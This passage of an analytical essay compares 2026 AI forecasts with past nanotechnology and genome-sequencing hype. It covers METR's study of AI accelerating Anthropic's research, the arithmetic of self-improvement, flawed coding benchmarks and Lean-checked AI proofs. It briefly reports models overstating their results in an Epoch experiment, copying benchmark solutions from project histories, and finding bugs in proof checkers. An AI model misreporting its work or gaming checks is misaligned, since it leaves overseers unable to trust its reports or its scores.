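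In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) made a similar comparison at 80% reliability, using METR-style horizons estimated from a broader index of test scores. These horizons were 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's workplace data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. Some of this gap may come from tasks that were impossible to complete as assigned. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker would have no 80% horizon.

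If Naam is right about the factor of 33, AI would handle real work of any given length only about 18 months after it handled METR's tasks of that length, since 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. But this assumes that both horizons are growing equally fast, and Naam reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Four months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the forecasts are wrong about the speed as well as the starting point.

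METR has been trying to address this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated its measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one task, AI models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The best models are now rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

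### What experts expected

METR's chart is too recent to explain why AI forecasts gained followers before 2025, but surveys cover a longer period. Each date below is the median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, though the 2026 survey defined that AI more strictly than the first survey did.

| Survey | Who answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
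| 2012–13 | 170 people, many at AI conferences | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts and skilled forecasters | 2050 | 24 |

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used nearly the same question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date hardly changed between the first two surveys, but became 13 years earlier in the third. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the little over a year between the last two surveys.

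The last row comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the institute asked about AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's date was 2050, ten years later than the date people gave in 2012–13. So not every group of experts keeps bringing the date forward.

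These answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked separately in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers gave a median answer of 2116, which is 69 years after their median of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The two questions should have nearly the same answer, so a median such as 2047 is some evidence of the researchers' mood but a poor basis for planning.

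People who forecast AI full-time tend to give earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their dates largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lee points to another forecast for 2027, in an investor's annual report on AI. It doesn't define what is supposed to arrive, so in a year's time its author could call almost any result a success.

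### From grey goo to AI

In July 2008 people attending a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians, including these:

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
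| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of people at a conference on catastrophes, nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction. Respondents thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to kill a million people, and they worried far less about an accident such as grey goo than about a war. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. The results exclude people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero, and people who attend such a conference probably worry about catastrophes more than most.

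Twelve years later, the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute, estimated in *The Precipice* that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century was one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Unlike the earlier estimates, his did not include a separate figure for nanotechnology.

The median estimate of AI's danger did not rise as AI forecasts grew, but the people making the estimate changed. When the 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, the median was again 5%. In 2008 this was the view of people at a conference on catastrophes, and by 2023 it was the view of thousands of people who build AI. In a newer survey of AI researchers, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half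 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Funders also shifted their attention. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review of molecular manufacturing, which GiveWell published, found no scientific consensus on whether it was feasible and no focused effort to develop it. In 2013, the Foresight Institute took in $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, so he was not a hostile outsider.

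The review also gave funders good reasons to wait. The experts Beckstead interviewed thought a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government pursued it in secret. People who wanted to reduce the risk also had little to work on. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making molecular manufacturing safer, whereas two organisations had already proposed agendas for AI.

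Open Philanthropy later made AI one of its main causes. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, nearly 37 times Foresight's income for 2013.

Nanotechnologists took up AI too. Drexler published a long report on AI safety in 2019. He later wrote, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", and that readers could largely set his nanotechnology aside for now. He still believes in nanotechnology, but he thinks AI-driven robotics and automated research will have broadly similar effects, and he expects AI to set the pace of molecular design anyway. The Foresight Institute still has a nanotechnology programme and now also funds AI safety research.

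### Did money and publicity do it?

A sceptic could say more simply that AI forecasts grew because rich companies repeated them. AI companies need investors, and bold forecasts attract them. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, in a "blockbuster" offering. Investors and journalists pass METR's chart around, and Nguyen and Fithian presume that it has helped to convince people of AI's future returns.

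The order of events counts against money and publicity as the main explanation. The Toronto team won its contest with two graphics cards, and Google bought the team's tiny company afterwards. OpenAI likewise received its largest investments after its models had started to work. Nanotechnology also had plenty of publicity, including a president's speech, a best-selling thriller and a forecast of a trillion-dollar market, but the assembler forecasts still faded when there were no results. Biotechnology had decades of generous funding, and the price of a new drug still rose.

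Publicity probably affected some people's forecasts. The model behind the first ChatGPT was only a modest advance on models researchers could already use, so anyone who brought their forecast forward because of it was partly reacting to the public's excitement. GPT-4 was a larger advance and came out before the 2023 survey, so nobody can say how much of the 13-year shift was due to publicity and how much to technical progress.

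Revenue is better evidence than investment because a customer who renews a subscription has tried the product. Revenue is evidence that current models are useful, but it is little help in predicting when a much better one will arrive.

Money matters mainly because it helps cause AI progress. The scaling laws let companies turn money into better models, so a forecast that attracts investment helps make itself true, as Kurzweil had argued about technology in general. Drexler never had this advantage because no one knew how to build an assembler, even with a billion dollars.

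AI forecasts are also vulnerable if spending stops growing. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Ten times that would be close to Germany's annual output, and a hundred times would exceed that of the United States. Companies can't keep multiplying their budgets for long, so forecasts that extend far beyond the next few years have to rely on cheaper chips and better methods.

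## Is AI that improves AI like a machine that copies itself?

Nanotechnology and AI forecasters both relied on a feedback loop, but the nanotechnology loop could not start until somebody had built a complete assembler, which could then build more. AI can speed up AI research while people still do the parts it can't, and in 2026 it probably began to do so at some leading companies. How far this speedup goes depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on how much of the work still needs people or scarce computer chips.

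### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler's imaginary replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so one replicator would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, which take ten hours. More than nine-tenths of those copies would appear in the last 4,000 seconds.

The calculation needs one complete replicator to start from. Suppose a machine can make every part of itself except the reactive tip of its arm, and chemists supply 100 tips a day. The supply of tips then limits growth to 100 machines a day, or about 42 in ten hours, even though the machines do nearly all the work. Nobody has built even this partial replicator, and CBN's chemists make all of its tools by ordinary synthesis.

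Once it started, the assembler's loop would be simpler than AI's. The billionth copy would be no harder to make than the second, as long as the raw materials lasted, whereas an AI that has found the easy improvements to AI has to look for harder ones. But a copied assembler would be only as good as the original, while an AI that succeeds at AI research produces a better AI researcher.

### Good's argument

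I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how AI could improve AI in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

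The argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. If each generation were only slightly better and took twice as long to design as the one before, machines would keep improving without any explosion.

Good's version also has a threshold, since his machine must beat people at everything, but the loop can start long before that. AI research consists of many tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A model that can do only some of these tasks still gives researchers more time for the others. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives one example. Several teams at the company used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell as AI agents got better at this, and one team stopped holding the sessions and worked on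 other improvements instead.

### When the loop speeds up

People who study this loop often describe its strength with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Software efficiency is how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per day. The next doubling then comes sooner if it takes less than twice as much research as the last one.

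| r | Work needed for the next doubling | Research done per day | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as much | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much | The same |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 2 times as much | 0.71 times as long |

So progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 0.5, the next two take two years and four years. If r is 2, the next two take eight and a half months and six months, and the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within three and a half years. That can't happen, because experiments take time and software can only get so efficient. In practice r would fall as researchers used up the good ideas.

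Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 1.2, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the one before, but if r is 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long as the one before.

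Better historical data might not narrow this range much. The numbers of AI researchers and chips grew together for years, so it's hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone. Ho and Whitfill, two Epoch AI researchers, argue that the whole debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

### The work that people still do

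Until AI does all the research, the unautomated part limits the gain. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers that split a job among several processors. If p is the share of working time that a machine speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster than before and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times faster. Speeding up the AI's share even more can make the job at most five times faster, because the people's share still takes a fifth of the original time.

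The maximum speed-up rises steeply as the automated share of the work approaches 100%. Automating 90% allows a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold one. A company could therefore automate most of its research and gain only a modest speed-up, then gain a much larger one as AI took over the last few tasks.

Kwa, a METR researcher, has applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Not all of his colleagues agree with his assumptions. Real bottlenecks are also usually less strict than this. For example, when coding takes very little effort, a researcher can try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

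But this adjustment also makes the time savings look larger than they are. Epoch AI studied engineers working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex and called its estimates of time saved an upper bound. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else, rather than writing all the same code by hand.

### Did AI double the pace at Anthropic?

The most detailed outside investigation was METR's study of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company between mid-August and the end of October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

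METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

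Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

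An index can also rise faster for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started building "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents did very little research then, so a near-doubling of the pace is not enough to show that AI caused it. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and its case for AI as the cause depends heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic told METR that the information could help its competitors, which is believable, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

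### From twice the progress to ten times the work

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the reasons:

1. Capabilities depend on the amount of computing used in training as well as on better methods. If the growth of computing didn't speed up, the methods had to improve two to three times as fast.
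2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. By November she thought it might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which seems to support her, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey it partly relied on provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

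Amdahl's formula gives another check. A tenfold speed-up means the work takes a tenth of the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of the company's research that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

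If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. AI does help with tasks that people lead, and it probably improved between August and November, but a sevenfold gain across all of those tasks seems unlikely. Either the gain was less than tenfold or something else was speeding up the research.

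### Do the chips run out?

The obvious candidate is computing power. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument starts from a model that Greenblatt proposed:

rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

To make progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing, a company needs 5.3 times as much labour. With 2.5 times as much computing for experiments, it needs only 2.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for those extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He infers the extra chips from the incentive, and outsiders can't see how many Anthropic added.

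The dispute matters because a feedback loop made only of software could run very fast, but one that needs more chips is limited by how fast factories can make them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to. A shortage of computing power could weaken the second link, because even a million brilliant researchers would achieve little if they had to queue to run experiments.

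Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this objection, because extra labour had already made progress about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in computing. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the findings rule out less. Either way, computing could become a tighter limit later. METR said it foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

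Earlier data don't settle whether research labour can replace computing. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared spending on the two at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete for those chips with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

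In December, Anthropic's chief science officer gave some evidence on each side of this question. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' loss before later training. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This suggests that AI agents could achieve a lot by improving methods, even without larger training runs. But he also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments. His loss figures measure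 how fast the models improved, but not how much of the improvement was due to AI.

### What OpenAI and Google found

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier read records of the tasks its researchers gave to agents. The classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, where the outcome was clear, and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) extended the figures to October. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

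Some of this increase may reflect researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also varied a lot by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If agents succeed only a quarter of the time at a job that everything else depends on, a person still has to do most of that job.

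OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, the answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. The question was hypothetical, and a team can't easily replace the particular people it would lose. Still, the result is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and the two companies' agents are unlikely to differ that much.

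By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but running time is a poor guide to the quality of the work. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about poor judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents may therefore be starting to contribute research ideas too.

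Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", and its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and a larger organisational effort. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

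A few weeks later the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both statements could be true if the agents improved quickly in between. But only the first came with measurements, and by late November an executive had good commercial reasons to sound as advanced as his rivals. Google's October finding is what Amdahl's formula predicts for a company that had automated writing code but little else.

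### Can agents find the ideas?

The studies inside companies can't easily separate an agent's ideas from those of the person using it. Epoch AI tried to separate them in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", published in October 2026. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

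GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

One method is a small sample, and human researchers try many ideas that fail before they publish one that works. A fairer test would give several human teams the same problem and budget. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on such case studies, warns that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while real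 research is often less clear.

However, an AI company may not need one brilliant agent. If thousands of agents each have a small chance of finding something useful, and experiments can identify the successes using little compute, poor judgment matters less. This works best for small changes that researchers can test on small networks. When an idea's value only becomes clear in a very large training run, the company can afford to test only a few ideas and has to choose them well.

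### Where the assembler comparison holds

The assembler's self-copying loop never started because nobody built a complete first machine. AI doesn't need to be complete in this way, because an AI that does a fifth of the research is already useful, and its makers can also sell it to people who do no research.

The missing arm tip has a closer parallel in AI. Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI doing nearly all of the research, including choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment, which is what agents are worst at. They also depend on r staying above 1 with whatever chips are available. The evidence from 2026 comes from companies where people still make the main decisions and the supply of chips keeps growing, so it can't show what happens when AI does everything. AI forecasters are therefore extrapolating to something nobody has observed, as Drexler was, though they start from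 a loop that already runs.

AI forecasts also depend less on runaway growth than the nanotechnology forecasts did. Davidson is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but thinks fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further. At three times the pace, progress that would otherwise take until 2036 would take a little over three years.

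## Do AI benchmarks repeat the mistake made with DNA sequencing?

DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper without making medicines cheaper to find, because reading genomes was not what held drug researchers back. AI benchmark scores can mislead people in a similar way. They measure how well a model answers test questions, but people want it to do useful work, and scores have risen much faster than measured gains in productivity or profit. In 2026, however, AI also produced results that people wanted for their own sake, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. How reliably a rising score indicates useful work depends largely on how easily people can check that work.

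### Tests that wore out

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as web search. Tools explain only a little of the rise, since an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* section of its model card. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there.

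The models probably got much better at answering hard questions. But the examiners already knew the answers, so even a full set of correct answers would add no new knowledge.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, has a different problem, which is that some of its tasks are flawed. It consists of 500 tasks from real open-source software projects. The model gets a description and the old code, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned.

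That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's fix exactly when given a fragment of one problem's description.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but the best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of its launch in September 2025. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Some models had also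 copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Relying on worn-out AI tests is somewhat different from the sequencing mistake, because the price of a genome really did fall. Better tests would make AI scores more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate score could be a poor guide to useful work.

### From scores to time and money

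In a study published in March 2026, METR examined the gap directly by asking four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the results for this inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

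The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises the work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Researchers can test whether AI saves time by choosing at random which tasks people may use it for. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers took longer with AI, but that result is out of date because the tools were much weaker than today's. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026.

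| Developers | Time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with no speed-up, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. Including the missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, though the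 size of the increase is unknown.

Other methods give larger estimates. METR used an AI judge to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for their January 2026 tasks without AI, and the result was 1.5 to 13 times as long. It called these figures a soft upper bound. In a survey that METR published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew that developers had previously overestimated how much AI helped them, gave the lowest answers of any group.

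Profits have moved even less than working times. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. About 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of all respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025). Over the same year, the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%.

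### When the result is what people wanted

Sequencing a patient's genome does not cure their illness, but proving the Riemann hypothesis would settle the question mathematicians want answered.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how Claude tried and failed to prove it but improved a related result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

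Volunteers checked it within a day. They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** Buzzard shows how this can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it allows all three of the numbers being raised to a power to be zero. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
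2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Could it exploit a bug in the checker?** Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, all accepted the proof.

Buzzard found that about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hasty reader could easily have assumed so.

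Other theorems have arrived in the same way. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

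AI has produced useful results in software too. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In a smaller example reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5 worked for nine and a half hours from a 19-page specification by Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick. It built a tool for analysing survey answers, which he said researchers had needed for years.

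Finding out whether a drug candidate works takes longer than checking a formal proof. Nobody can completely describe patients' bodies, so laboratory tests can only approximate how the drug will act in them, and the company still needs a trial. A theorem follows from its definitions and the rules of logic, and a proof checker checks every step against those rules. Once the proof passes and people have confirmed that the statement is the intended one, no experiment could show that the theorem fails in practice.

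A program is a less perfect case, but people can run it and see what it does. Engineers rewriting an old program can also give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs.

### The price of a check

A little arithmetic shows when better AI should lead to better outcomes. Suppose each attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and works with probability p. Then on average

cost per success = (g + c) / p

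Here are two invented examples. The drug's testing cost and success rate are the round numbers used earlier to explain the price of medicines.

| | Producing an attempt (g) | Checking it (c) | Chance it works (p) | Cost per success | Cost if attempts were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | $9 | $1 | 1 in 50 | $500 | $50 |
| Drug | $20 million | $200 million | 1 in 10 | $2.2 billion | $2 billion |

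Free attempts would save 90% of the cost of the theorem but only 9% of the cost of the drug. The first row is close to real prices. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system in which an AI proposed proofs and Lean checked them. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for hundreds of dollars each. A cheap check also limits the harm from failed attempts, since a computer can discard 49 wrong proofs.

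So the sequencing mistake recurs mainly where checking the result is slow or expensive. However, better AI might also raise p, which would help with drugs as much as theorems. A quick check also has to test what people want. SWE-bench's tests take little time to run, but maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed, much as a drug can pass a fast laboratory test and do nothing for patients.

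### Mathematics, software and business

Mathematics fits the rule best, and its checks are becoming easier and more reliable. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how mathematicians can use AI to check their own papers formally. AI models caused a scare in 2026 when they became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. Volunteers then used the checker on Alpöge's code. The largest proofs still need powerful hardware. When an Anthropic model translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

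AI can also help with proofs written in ordinary language. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours.

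However, mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and no program can check that. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page guide, written with AI, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. If understanding is the outcome that matters, the Lean proof is a very good tool for reaching it, but most of the work remains to be done.

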